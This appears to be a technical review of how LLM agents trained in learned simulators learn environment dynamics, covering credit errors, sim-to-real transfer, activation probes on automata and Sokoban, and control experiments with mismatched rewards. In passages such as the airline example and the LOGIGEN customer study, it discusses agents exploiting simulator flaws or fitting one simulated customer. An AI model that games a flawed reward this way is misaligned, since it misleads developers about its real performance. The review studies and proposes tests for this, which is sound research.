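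A single wrong score changes the credit for every attempt in a GRPO group. In the earlier cloth example, one attempt in four succeeded and received an advantage of +1.73. If the scorer also accepts one of the failures, the rewards become 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages become +1, +1, −1 and −1. The real success now gets less credit than before, and the accepted failure gets the same credit as the real success.

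Errors also accumulate over an episode. A simulator usually learns from recordings in which all the earlier replies are correct, but in use it must continue from its own earlier replies, including any mistakes. The problem is well known in video generation. *PrimeSim* (Davies, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a video simulator for robots, deals with it by also training on sequences it generated itself.

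Single-step accuracy can be used to estimate the size of the problem. In *From Word to World*, Li and colleagues (not the Simia-RL team) fine-tuned a simulator of WebShop, an artificial shopping site, that predicted the next page exactly in 79% of steps. If errors were independent, only about 10% of ten-step episodes would be error-free. The same team's ALFWorld simulator was 99.87% accurate, so under the same assumption about 96% of thirty-step episodes would be error-free.

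The simulator is also less reliable for agents that behave unlike those in its training data. The simulators in *From Word to World* were trained on episodes played by GPT-4o, and they were often less faithful when a weaker agent, GPT-4o-mini, took less sensible actions. Adding episodes from other agents to the training data helped. In ScienceWorld, when GPT-4o-mini's actions in the simulator were replayed in the real environment, they had succeeded 49% as often as the agent did when acting there directly. With the added episodes, this rose to 81%.

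Reinforcement learning makes this worse because it shifts the agent towards actions whose success rate the simulator overestimates. Suppose an airline agent asks for the booking number in 95% of attempts and skips it in 5%. Asking succeeds 60% of the time in both the simulator and reality. Skipping succeeds 80% of the time in the simulator but never in reality. At the start, the agent scores 61% in the simulator and 57% in reality, so the simulator looks accurate. If training makes the agent skip the number every time, the simulated score rises to 80% and the real one falls to zero. A developer who checked the simulator only against the original agent would not have anticipated the drop.

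### Success that carries over to the real environment

*From Word to World* measures how well success in a simulator carries over to the real environment, meaning the original programmed one. An agent plays an episode in the simulator, and the researchers then replay its actions in the real environment. The table gives average success rates for seven commercial models, with a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B as the simulator. TextWorld is another collection of text games.

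| Environment | Playing in the real environment | Playing in the simulator | Replaying the simulated actions in the real environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 61.5% | 58.2% | 59.2% |
| ScienceWorld | 45.4% | 42.1% | 41.1% |
| TextWorld | 99.5% | 99.9% | 91.6% |
| WebShop | 30.2% | 21.8% | 20.1% |

Replayed actions succeeded almost as often as ordinary play in ALFWorld, and about two-thirds as often in WebShop. The WebShop result is much better than the estimate that 10% of episodes are error-free would suggest, evidently because many errors don't affect the purchase. Most of the remaining gap came from search results, which the simulator can't predict. When the researchers began GPT-4o's episodes with real search results, its replayed actions went from succeeding 56% as often as its ordinary play to almost as often.

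Some serious scoring errors don't show up in the averages. GPT-4o-mini won every TextWorld game in the simulator, but its actions won only 69.4% of the games when replayed in the real environment. If the agent were trained with GRPO in a simulator like this, it would learn nothing from the roughly 30% of games it had actually lost, because every attempt would be scored as a success.

The agents in the airline example did not train in the simulator, so that experiment doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues came closer in a separate experiment, where they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 successful episodes from either the real environment or the simulator. The two resulting agents did equally well in ScienceWorld. However, they learned by imitating finished episodes, so they had no opportunity to search for the simulator's weaknesses during training.

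PrimeSim is a learned robotics simulator that takes a robot's planned movements and generates what three cameras would see. Davies and colleagues trained it on 30,110 hours of demonstrations from 22 kinds of robot, and report that it is accurate enough to train robot policies with GRPO. A policy's success rate in PrimeSim predicted its success rate in LIBERO, a programmed physics simulator, with a correlation of 0.99. This shows that PrimeSim is very good at comparing policies, but not that its success rates are correct, since a simulator that overstated every rate by 20 points would have a correlation of 1. The result shows that learned simulators can be useful for training, but the policies control robots from camera images, so it is weak evidence about what an LLM agent learns from a learned simulator.

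Successful transfer is also weak evidence that an agent has learned how its environment works, since habits can transfer too. Simia-RL, GenEnv and the replay experiment all measured the agents' task success, not how well they could predict the environment.

### An agent that adapts to one simulated customer

Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LOGIGEN*, found signs that an agent can fit itself to a simulator. Their agents handle customer requests by calling tools that change a database. The database is real software that enforces the company's rules, and the reward depends on an exact comparison between the final database and the correct one. The customer is the only part of the simulator played by a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2. An agent can learn to get more out of this particular customer, even though it can't earn reward by fooling a judge.

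Zeng and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model twice, changing only the temperature of the simulated customer. Temperature controls how random a model's word choices are. The customer's replies to the same situation were nearly identical at 0.1 and varied much more at 1.0. The researchers then tested both agents on τ²-Bench, with either DeepSeek-V3.2 or GPT-4.1 as the customer.

The agent with the predictable customer earned higher rewards in training, and sooner, than the agent with the more varied customer. Its test scores with DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed high throughout, but its scores with GPT-4.1 rose at first and then declined. In the retail tasks, the GPT-4.1 scores peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The agent with the more varied customer held steady or improved with GPT-4.1, and eventually overtook the other agent.

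Because the tools and the scoring stayed the same, the decline must have come from the change of customer. The agent had learned something that worked with DeepSeek-V3.2 but not with GPT-4.1. Zeng and colleagues suggest it found phrasings that drew extra hints or favourable answers from the customer, but they don't report examples. A simpler possibility is that a repetitive customer gave the agent too little variety to learn from. The results come from one comparison, and GPT-4.1 is only a stand-in for real people.

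The experiment doesn't show whether the agent could predict what DeepSeek-V3.2 would say. The agent might have formed a false belief that customers in general give up a booking number when asked in a certain way, or it might have learned only to ask that way. A tester could distinguish these by asking the agent to predict the customer's next message before and after training, with each model playing the customer.

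LOGIGEN's main result, a success rate of 79.5% on τ²-Bench, may partly reflect familiarity with the model that played the customer. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both training and the test, though in training it ran at a higher temperature of 1.0, which makes replies more varied. GPT-5 achieved a similar score of 80.0%, but with GPT-4.1 as the customer.

### Can the policy predict its own scorer?

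Liu and colleagues tested directly whether a policy could anticipate its simulator. They had trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on regulations such as the American rules on insider trading, with later amendments removed, to see whether it would find the loopholes that the amendments had closed. The policy could read the regulation and the scoring criteria, but not the simulator's list of actions or the rules for their consequences. It wrote each plan in one step, without receiving any replies. It could therefore learn about the simulator only through the reward.

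The researchers collected 441 pairs of plans across 32 sets of regulations. Both plans in a pair answered the same prompt at the same stage of training, but only one had earned a positive outcome score. The researchers showed the policy model the prompt and both plans, and asked which plan the scoring system would rate higher. They presented each pair in both orders, for 882 questions.

The model chose the successful plan 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It mostly favored whichever plan came first, choosing it 66.0% of the time when it was the successful one and 58.5% of the time when it wasn't. The quality of the plans shifted its choice by only 7.5 points. If all 882 answers were independent, the 95% interval for its accuracy would be about 50.4% to 57.0%, but it could be wider because plans for the same regulation have much in common.

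Liu and colleagues take the result as evidence that the policy's strategies exploit the regulations and not the simulator's preferences. The result counts against the policy having an explicit model of the scorer that it could use when asked, since such a model should have let it do much better.

But a policy trained on reward can learn to write what its scorer rewards without being able to say what that is. Suppose the simulator gives points to any plan that mentions an independent auditor. GRPO would make such plans more frequent, and after a while nearly all of the policy's plans might mention one. The comparison test would miss this habit, because both plans in a typical pair would mention an auditor and their scores would differ for some other reason. Matching the plans by prompt and training stage makes the comparison fair, but it also keeps the test from detecting habits that the plans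 share.

It is also unclear what the test shows about training, because Liu and colleagues don't specify whether "the policy LLM" they asked was the model before or after training, and they don't compare the two. If it was the original model, its failure isn't evidence of what reinforcement learning taught it.

A test of habits would measure what the policy tends to write, not what it says about the scorer. For a plan y and prompt x, the tester can calculate how much training changed the plan's log-probability:

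Δ(y) = log π_trained(y|x) − log π_base(y|x)

Another model should write the plans, because training directly raises the probability of the policy's own successful plans. If Δ is usually larger for the plan that the simulator scores higher, training has moved the policy towards plans that the simulator rewards. The policy may have moved because those plans are better under the regulations, so the most informative pairs are the ones the simulator scores incorrectly.

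### Using the simulator's mistakes as a test

The same idea works for predictions. When a transition differs between the simulator and the real environment, the agent's prediction can show which of the two it has learned. The test proposed below builds on this.

The tester first needs a set of cases where the simulator and the real environment disagree. One way to find them is to replay simulated episodes in the real environment, as in *From Word to World*, and stop at the first reply that differs in substance. Later replies are less useful because the two environments are by then in different states. The tester should also generate each of these simulator replies several times and keep only the consistent errors, since an agent is unlikely to learn a mistake that happened once.

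The tester then shows the agent the situation and the action, and compares the log-probabilities the agent assigns to the simulated and real replies. Both replies need the same format and style, since an agent trained on o4-mini's prose might otherwise give the simulated reply a higher probability because of its wording. For the refund request without a booking number, the two replies could be "Refund issued" and "Refund rejected".

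The tester has to ask the base model the same questions, because it learned from much the same kind of text as the simulator and may already make the same mistakes. In a system like Simia-RL, the tester should also question the checkpoint between imitation and reinforcement learning, because the synthetic transcripts may already have taught the agent some of the simulator's errors.

Suppose the tester finds 200 disagreements. The base model prefers the simulator's reply on 80 of them (40%) and the trained agent on 110 (55%). Training moved 50 answers towards the simulator and 20 towards reality. The standard error of the difference, using the formula for paired answers, is

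√(70 − 30²/200) / 200

or about 4.0 percentage points. The 95% interval for the 15-point shift runs from about 7 to 23 points, so it is unlikely to be chance in the choice of questions. As with any probe, the tester would need several training runs to draw a conclusion about the method in general.

Part of such a shift could come from guessing, because an agent whose knowledge had deteriorated would drift from 40% towards 50%. To check for this, the tester can add 200 transitions on which the simulator and reality agree, each paired with a false alternative. If accuracy on these rises from 70% to 82%, the agent has become better at predicting in general but worse where the simulator is wrong.

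An ordinary prediction probe would probably miss the problem, even if it were scored against the real environment. If the simulator and the real environment disagree on only 5% of transitions, the base model's overall accuracy is 0.95 × 70 + 0.05 × 60, or 69.5%, and the trained agent's is 0.95 × 82 + 0.05 × 45, or about 80.2%. The overall gain of nearly 11 points would hide a 15-point loss on the transitions where the simulator is wrong.

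The table shows how to read the main combinations.

| Where simulator and reality disagree | Where they agree | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts towards the simulator's reply | Improves | The agent learned the simulator's dynamics, including its errors |
| Shifts towards the real reply | Improves | The agent learned general rules that override the errors, perhaps with help from pretraining |
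| No change | Improves | The agent learned what the two have in common, or became better at using what it already knew |
| No change | No change | Training changed the agent's actions and not its predictions |

The tester can also let the agent act in the same situations. If the agent sends refund requests without a booking number but predicts that the airline will reject them, it has a habit that the simulator rewarded but does not believe the requests will work.

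A developer who controls the simulator can test more cleanly whether an agent learns the simulator's mistakes by planting them. One copy of the agent trains in a simulator that issues refunds without a booking number but requires one for seat changes. Another copy trains in a simulator with these two rules reversed. If each copy comes to predict its own simulator's rules, pretraining can't explain the difference, since both started from the same weights. The developer also doesn't have to search for natural errors and can choose how often each planted mistake occurs.

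Planted mistakes would also test the prediction from value equivalence that reward training teaches mainly what the reward depends on. Some would decide whether the agent succeeds, like the refund rule, and others would have no effect on the score, such as a wrong arrival time in a flight record the agent reads. If the agent learns only through the reward, it should pick up the refund rule far more readily than the arrival time. An agent that also trains on predicting the simulator's replies should learn both, because its loss treats everything in those replies as correct, including the mistakes.

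## Does the network hold the hidden state on which its reward depends?

The tests so far depend on what an agent writes, or on the probability it gives to a reply. But an agent may use information it can't report. A household agent that always goes back to the right microwave for its mug must represent the mug's location in some form, even if it can't say where the mug is. Researchers can look for such information in the network's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it reads. Richens and colleagues note that examining activations may reveal what an agent knows even when it plans too badly for their own procedure to work.

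### Reading a state from activations

The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers fit to a network whose weights they leave unchanged. They run the network through many episodes, record its activations h at each step and label each record with the true state. The probe gives every possible state k a score,

score_k = w_k · h + b_k

and predicts the state with the highest one. Training adjusts only the probe's own weights, w and b, and the test uses episodes that the probe has not seen.

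If a microwave is closed in 80% of steps, a probe that always answers "closed" is right 80% of the time. A recovery score corrects for this:

recovery = (acc − maj) / (1 − maj)

Here acc is the probe's accuracy and maj is the accuracy of always guessing the most common state. A probe that is right 90% of the time about the microwave has a recovery of (0.9 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.8), or 0.5. The probe gap is acc − maj, which is 0.1 in this case.

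A high score can also come from the probe itself, which may have learned the task from its training labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this, using probes that predict a word's part of speech. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. No network could have learned these labels, so any success on this control task comes from the probe memorising them. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control, while a more flexible probe, a small neural network, scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The gap between the two scores, called selectivity, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the flexible one, so the linear probe's score is much better evidence of what the network encodes.

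Episodes with many steps need a further control, because a probe may be able to predict the state from the step number alone. In a cleaning task, for example, a cloth is usually dirty early on and clean near the end. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem by shuffling the true labels among records from the same position in the sequence. A probe that does better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones must be using something other than position.

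### Changing the activation and watching the action

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. To test for use, researchers edit the activation so that the probe's prediction changes to a different state, then check whether the network's output changes as it should for that state. They compare the effect with that of an equally large edit in a random direction.

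Much of this work is modelled on research with Othello-GPT. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained this small language model to continue lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. A flexible probe of the model's activations could tell whether each square was empty, black or white, with an error rate as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% for a network with random weights. When the researchers edited the activations to change one square, the model's predicted moves mostly became those that were legal on the altered board, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit.

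Linear probes that classified the discs in Othello-GPT's board state as black or white had error rates above 20%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network instead represented whether a disc belonged to the player about to move. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy. A probe can therefore fail because its labels don't match how the network represents the state. Othello-GPT was trained only to predict moves, without a reward, so it is evidence about prediction training.

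Some researchers instead delete the probe's direction from the activations and check whether performance holds up. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that a network can still need the state when it does, although some researchers conclude otherwise. If a network stores the same fact in two places, deleting one copy makes the original probe fail, but a new probe can read the other copy, and so can the rest of the network. In small networks that tracked parity or bracket depth, new probes regained the original accuracy in every case Jiang checked. When Jiang kept deleting directions until no linear probe beat chance, two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy, while deleting equally many random directions lowered accuracy by under 3%.

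### An automaton that the agent only partly controls

*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, July 2026), a study by an independent researcher, is the most direct test of whether a network trained on reward learns the hidden state. Its main agents are small recurrent networks with about 63,000 weights, not language models. They start from random weights, so none of the information they hold can come from pretraining.

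The environment is a finite automaton, a machine with a few states and a fixed rule that determines its next state from its current state and the latest symbol. In the parity task, the symbols are 0 and 1, and the state is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. At each step, the agent chooses the next symbol with probability 0.5, and otherwise the environment draws one at random. The agent sees every symbol and the number of steps left, but never the state. It earns a reward of 1 if the automaton ends in an accepting state (for parity, an even count) and 0 otherwise. To track the state, the network has to apply some form of the automaton's rule to the whole sequence of symbols.

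Because the automaton is known, Allchin can calculate the best possible return by working backwards from the end. If V(q,r) is the probability of success from state q with r steps left under perfect play, then

V(q,r) = 0.5 × (value after the best symbol) + 0.5 × (average value after a random symbol)

In the parity task with one step left, a perfect agent always succeeds if it controls the step and succeeds half the time if it doesn't. It controls the step with probability 0.5, so the value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 from either state. With two steps left, every symbol leads to a state worth 0.75, so the value is still 0.75, and the same holds for any length. Random play succeeds half the time. Only the last symbol matters, and an agent can choose it correctly only if it knows the count.

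Allchin takes three measurements:

- **Normalised reward** is the agent's success rate divided by the best possible one. Random play on parity scores 0.5/0.75, or 0.67.
- **The state probe** is a linear probe for the automaton's true state, fitted to the agent's activations during its own play.
- **Supervised capacity** is the accuracy of the same kind of network after direct training on the true state. It reached 100% on parity and the counting tasks described below, even on sequences four times longer than those in training, so the network was large enough.

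If an agent scores badly on the probe when the capacity is full, training failed to teach it something it could have learned.

### How much state the reward taught

With a weak training method, A2C, the agents learned nothing about parity. A2C makes an action more likely when the reward that follows exceeds a learned estimate of the expected reward. When it credited every step with the final reward, as plain GRPO does, the agents' normalised reward was 0.66, the same as random play, and the probe gap was 0.01. Five times as much training left both unchanged. On a counter with three states, however, the extra training raised the reward from 0.51 to 0.95 and the probe gap from 0.02 to 0.34.

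A stronger method, PPO, reuses each batch of episodes for several limited updates and estimates more carefully which steps helped. On parity, it raised the reward to about 0.80 and the probe gap to between 0.13 and 0.20, with large differences between runs. Allchin had written down in advance what each outcome would mean, and the result supported the view that the weak optimiser, more than the sparse reward, had kept the network from learning the state.

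Allchin then trained agents with PPO on counters of increasing size. The symbols spell out a binary number, and the agent succeeds if the number is divisible by k, so the hidden state is the remainder after dividing by k. The last column compares each agent's probe gap with the gap for an agent that was also trained on the true state.

| States in the counter | Normalised reward | Probe gap | Share of the reference gap |
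|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| 7 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| 11 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.31 |

The decline isn't smooth, and each row averages only five runs. The interval for the largest counter's probe gap is 0.12 to 0.26, so its share is between about 0.2 and 0.4. But the network clearly learned less of the state from reward training on the larger counters than on the smallest two, although it could represent all of them perfectly.

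Prediction training helped with the five-state counter, but only when the observations carried information about the state. Allchin added an extra symbol to each step and trained the agent to predict it. When the symbol was pure noise, the reward was 0.50 and the probe gap was 0.14. When it revealed the true state 10% of the time, the reward rose to 0.93 and the gap to 0.47, as large as the gap from training on the true state. Most of this improvement came from seeing the symbol, since agents that saw it without predicting it reached 0.90 and 0.38. Prediction mattered more when sequences were longer than those in training, raising the reward from 0.61 to 0.80.

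### Why some automata are harder

The difficult tasks tended to be **permutation automata**, in which no symbol ever sends two different states to the same next state. This property can be checked before any training. Parity is an example, because a 1 swaps even and odd and a 0 leaves both alone, so missing a single 1 makes the count wrong from then on. If the state is just the last symbol, each new symbol replaces the old state, and the agent can forget the past.

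Allchin tested this warning sign on 153 new, randomly generated automata, with five PPO runs on each. The probe counted as failing on an automaton if the average recovery was below 0.5.

| Type of automaton | State not recovered | State recovered, reward below 0.85 | State recovered, reward 0.85 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation (103) | 86 | 8 | 9 |
| Other (50) | 20 | 13 | 17 |

The probe failed on 83% of the permutation automata and 40% of the others. A flexible probe gave nearly the same result, as did cut-offs for recovery between 0.3 and 0.7, so the probes don't explain most of the failures. But the overall failure rate is a poor estimate for random automata, because Allchin deliberately included many permutation automata, and the hardest group makes up only about 1% of random automata that pass the study's filter.

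The proposed cause is a problem of credit assignment. Suppose an agent that can't yet count chooses a symbol in parity with ten steps to go. If the environment draws even one of the remaining symbols, even and odd become equally likely at the end, and the reward no longer depends on the agent's choice. The probability that the agent controls all ten is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. More generally, for an agent with probability c of controlling each step, Allchin proves that the learning signal for an action with s steps remaining is at most proportional to

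(c + (1 − c)σ)^s

where σ measures how much of the difference between states survives one random symbol. It is 0 for parity and about 0.81 for the five-state counter, so with ten steps left the factor is 0.001 for parity and 0.37 for the counter. The last action does affect the reward, but the right choice depends on the whole history, and an agent that hasn't learned to count finds that each symbol wins half the time.

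The proof assumes that the agent's later actions don't depend on its earlier action or the symbols that follow, which is reasonable only early in training. It explains why learning starts slowly, but doesn't show that learning is impossible. It also explains little about the 20 other automata on which the probe failed. Allchin looked for a structural property distinguishing them and found none.

This obstacle may be uncommon in the tasks that people give to LLM agents. Once a cloth is cleaned or a form is submitted, it stays that way, so the effect of an early action lasts until the reward arrives. Allchin extracted automata from seven real process logs, from areas such as loan applications and hospital billing. None was a permutation automaton, and the agents could learn all of them. The practical cases that were hard to learn were checksum rules, such as the one that validates product barcodes.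 However, seven logs are a small sample, and they were simplified.

### A missing state and a badly used one

An agent can earn low reward for two different reasons. On the barcode checksum, an agent fell 82 points short of the optimal return and the probe was near chance, so the agent had not learned the state. In another task, where the agent had to make the sequence end with 1000, its normalised reward was only 0.41 but the probe gap was 0.62, so the network held the state and the agent still chose badly. Allchin calls these a perception gap and a planning gap, respectively. The second agent might pass a prediction probe and the first fail it, although their scores alone would suggest much the same problem.

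Even when a probe can read the state, the agent may not use it. In a similar task, where the sequence had to end with 101, Allchin edited the activations to represent a different state. Across five training runs, the agent switched to the action that suited the new state in 4% to 47% of cases, compared with 4% to 7% for random edits. In two of the runs, the edits did no better than random ones. In seven agents that had also trained on the true state, the edits worked in 32% to 68% of cases, compared with 0% to 21% for random ones.

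Evidence for reward fitting would be an agent that earns high reward without learning the hidden state, and such agents were rare. Agents averaged at least 85% of the optimal return on 28 automata, and the probe recovered the state on all but two of these. Agents mostly performed poorly on the 106 automata where the probe failed, with a median of 48% of the optimal return. In this study, then, high reward was fairly good evidence that an agent had learned the state.

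But the choice of tasks probably contributed to this. Allchin discarded automata on which random play did almost as well as perfect play, and those are the ones where an agent could most easily earn a high reward without knowing how the automaton works. The symbols are also random, so no fixed routine works. In ALFWorld, by contrast, an agent can succeed every time by following the same route through a kitchen, so reward fitting could be more common there.

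### The same test on a language model

Allchin also tried the method on Qwen2.5 models, and describes this part as preliminary. The automaton was presented as a text exchange with a tool, which used arbitrary tokens in place of the symbols and didn't state the rule. The agent had to answer with a single action and no written reasoning, so it couldn't write down the count.

The untrained model already held some of the state. After eight steps of the five-state counter, a probe on the 3-billion-parameter model was right 61% of the time, against 20% by chance. After 24 steps it was near chance. The eight-step result fits with *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), which found that linear probes can recover beliefs about a hidden process from off-the-shelf language models that have read a long sequence of its output. On the counters with three or more states,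 direct training on the true state recovered about half of it at eight steps but only 13% to 25% at 24 steps. Models with 14 billion parameters did no better at 24 steps than models with 1.5 billion.

Reinforcement learning did not teach the models the five-state counter. A simple method similar to GRPO, which compares attempts within a group, lowered the reward. PPO left the reward and the probe results roughly unchanged.

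On a seven-state counter that the agent controlled 80% of the time, five of six PPO runs came close to the optimal return and then lost it. The probe's accuracy at recovering the hidden state did not track the reward. It was 87% on the untrained model, where chance was at most 20%. On two high-reward checkpoints from the same run, only 15 training updates apart, it was 100% and 46%. In another run, it was still 78% after the reward had collapsed to 6% of the optimum.

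No run earned a high reward without holding the hidden state. This is weak evidence that LLM agents don't learn to do so, because the experiment had little chance of finding such a case. At short lengths the state was there before training, and at long lengths no method raised the reward. The experiment does show that linear probes, like prediction probes, need the untrained model as a baseline. A probe score of 78% would look like proof of learning in a network that started from random weights, but here it is below the untrained model's score.

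### A network that learned to plan from reward

In the box-pushing game Sokoban, a network learned much more from reward alone. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent with no separate model of the game. Its recurrent network has an internal grid that matches the board and runs three rounds of computation before each move.

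The whole board is visible, so the researchers probed for the agent's plans instead of a hidden state. For each square, one probe predicted whether and from which side the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted whether and in which direction the agent would push a box off it. Both probes were far more accurate when given the network's activations than when given the raw board, so the network, not the probe, had computed the plan. When the agent had to stand still for five steps before moving, the plans that the probes read from its activations became more accurate with each extra round of computation.

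The agent also acted on these plans. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route, and edited the network's activations to favour the long one. Edits to the last layer made the agent walk the long way in 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% for random edits. They made it push a box the long way in 80.6% of cases, compared with 4.1% for random edits.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found part of the game's dynamics in the weights of a network of the same type. Some weights extend a planned path to the square that a move would reach, while others suppress moves into walls. The network stores the paths in 59 identifiable parts of its memory. Stopping those parts from carrying information between steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to 37 parts that don't store paths lowered it by 10.5%.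 Editing the path-storing parts directly changed the agent's own movements as intended in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for probe-based edits, because the probes had also picked up signals that merely accompanied the plan.

The contrast with Allchin's agents has several possible causes. Bush and colleagues trained their agent on 250 million steps, about 36 times as many as Allchin's standard PPO runs. Every level has a different layout, so a fixed routine is useless and the agent must reach many different goals. By the theorem on general agents, that should favour learning how the environment works. A box pushed into a corner also stays there, so a bad early move still affects the reward at the end. The board is also visible, so the network never has to remember a hidden count. The Sokoban result shows that reward can teach a network what its actions cause, but the network's grid suits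 the game unusually well, and an LLM has no such layout for a kitchen or an airline's booking system.

These methods are harder to apply to an LLM agent trained in a learned simulator, because the probe needs true states as labels. ALFWorld's list of facts can supply them, such as whether the mug is in the closed microwave. But a simulator such as o4-mini produces only text, which may have no consistent state behind it. Replaying the episodes in the real environment would give labels only until the simulator and the real environment diverge. The agent's history may also already contain the answer, so the most useful labels are facts that follow from the agent's actions but that no observation has stated. Even with these labels, the probe would show only that the agent tracks those facts in familiar episodes. It would take a separate test to show whether the agent has learned the rule behind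 them.

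## Do agents act better because they predict better?

After prediction training, agents often predict the environment's replies more accurately and also complete more tasks. RWML, for example, improved both in ALFWorld. The agents may complete more tasks because they now know what their actions do, or only because the training gave them thousands of rounds of practice at reading game text, reasoning about it and answering in a fixed format.

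One way to find out is to keep the training the same and corrupt what it teaches. Che and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, comparing four versions of the model:

- The base model had no further training.
- The model with true targets learned by the RWML method from 20,000 recorded transitions, earning a reward for each prediction close enough to the true reply.
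- The model with mismatched targets had the same training, but the researchers swapped the replies among the transitions. After "open microwave", the target might be a list of the objects on a desk.
- The model with a coin-flip reward wrote the same kind of predictions, but each one earned 1 or 0 at random.

None of the models received a reward for completing tasks. After training, each model answered the 1,200 held-out prediction questions and attempted every test task 64 times. A task that an agent solves in only 2 of 64 attempts adds little to pass@1, the average success rate per attempt, but counts in full towards pass@64.

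In ALFWorld, when the prompt listed the valid commands at each step, the results were as follows.

| Training | Prediction accuracy | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 45.75% | 11.48% | 56.20% |
| True targets | 57.00% | 37.30% | 83.94% |
| Mismatched targets | 27.25% | 34.55% | 83.21% |
| Coin-flip reward | 52.75% | 30.41% | 87.23% |

### Most of the gain survives false targets

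In ALFWorld, training with true targets raised pass@1 by 25.8 points over the base model. Mismatched targets raised it by 23.1 points, 89% as much, even though the resulting agent predicted much less accurately than the base model. The coin-flip reward produced 73% of the pass@1 gain from true targets and the highest pass@64 of all. Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on learning the correct outcomes.

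The researchers found the same pattern with a different training method, in which the model learns from a copy of itself that has seen the next observation. Showing the copy a mismatched observation lowered prediction accuracy from 59.1% to 43.8%, but pass@1 fell only from 29.3% to 26.7%, and pass@64 rose slightly.

If anything, correct knowledge seemed to matter less when the prompt didn't list the valid commands. One would expect it to matter more, because without the list the agent has to work out for itself what it can do.

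| Training | ALFWorld pass@1 | ALFWorld pass@64 | ScienceWorld prediction accuracy | ScienceWorld pass@1 | ScienceWorld pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.02% | 1.09% | 36.67% | 0.73% | 9.50% |
| True targets | 8.95% | 52.92% | 71.67% | 1.65% | 11.50% |
| Mismatched targets | 14.52% | 70.80% | 10.08% | 1.14% | 14.50% |
| Coin-flip reward | 14.34% | 74.09% | 33.92% | 1.25% | 16.00% |

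In ALFWorld, the agent with true targets did worst of the three trained agents on both measures. About 65% of its steps led to no executed action, compared with 50% for the agent with mismatched targets. In ScienceWorld, the agent with true targets had the lowest pass@64 of the three but the highest pass@1. The ScienceWorld scores are too low to show much, since pass@64 scores of 11.5% and 16% correspond to 23 and 32 solved tasks out of 200.

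However, the mismatched targets still carried some information about the environment. They were real ALFWorld replies, so a prediction could score well by resembling a typical reply. Che and colleagues tested whether this mattered by shuffling the scores among the eight predictions for each transition. Shuffling lowered pass@1 from 34.6% to 31.7% with mismatched targets and from 37.3% to 28.4% with true ones. An agent evidently benefits a little when the score depends on its prediction, even if the target is wrong.

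The experiment also changed only what the agent predicts when asked. An agent trained on mismatched targets may have learned to answer the prediction prompt with an unrelated observation while keeping the knowledge it uses to act. In one episode, the agent wrote in its reasoning that heating an apple in the microwave wouldn't work, but it issued the command anyway and completed the task. The audit shows that most of the gain in task success doesn't require the agent to state better predictions, but the agent may still use knowledge of the environment's dynamics to act. A linear probe of its activations would be a better test of that.

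Both games are programmed environments, but the result also matters for learned simulators, whose replies are sometimes wrong. If an agent can improve this much with mismatched targets that were nearly always wrong, its improvement after learning to predict a simulator's replies is not good evidence that those replies were accurate.

### What a coin flip does to prediction accuracy

The coin-flip reward also affects how to interpret a prediction probe. In ALFWorld, it raised prediction accuracy by 7 points, from 45.75% to 52.75%, although the reward contained no information about the environment. Treating the two sets of 1,200 answers as independent gives a standard error of 2.04 points and a 95% interval of about 3 to 11 points. The table applies the same calculation to the other comparisons.

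| Difference in prediction accuracy | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| True targets minus base model | +11.25 (7.3 to 15.2) | +35.00 (31.3 to 38.7) |
| Coin-flip reward minus base model | +7.00 (3.0 to 11.0) | −2.75 (−6.6 to 1.1) |
| True targets minus coin-flip reward | +4.25 (0.3 to 8.2) | +37.75 (34.1 to 41.4) |

In ALFWorld, the model gained 11.25 points, but only the 4.25-point difference from the coin-flip control clearly depends on the true replies, and the interval for that difference almost reaches zero. Without the control, a tester would credit the whole gain to learning about the environment. In ScienceWorld, random rewards did not improve prediction, so the gain from true targets almost certainly comes from their content. A gain over the base model may therefore come mostly from learning about the environment in one game but not in another, and a tester needs a control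 to tell.

These intervals are approximate and don't account for random variation between training runs. Che and colleagues trained each version only once, so the 7-point gain could be specific to that run. The results with shuffled scores make that less likely. The model can't learn from shuffled scores which of its predictions was better, yet its prediction accuracy in ALFWorld was 52.0% after training with shuffled scores for true targets and 49.6% with shuffled scores for mismatched targets, compared with 45.75% for the base model.

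### How an uninformative reward can improve an agent

Che and colleagues measured several changes in how the trained agents behaved. These are the figures for ALFWorld with the valid commands listed.

| Measure | Base | True targets | Mismatched targets | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps with no executed action | 63.3% | 19.4% | 14.3% | 19.5% |
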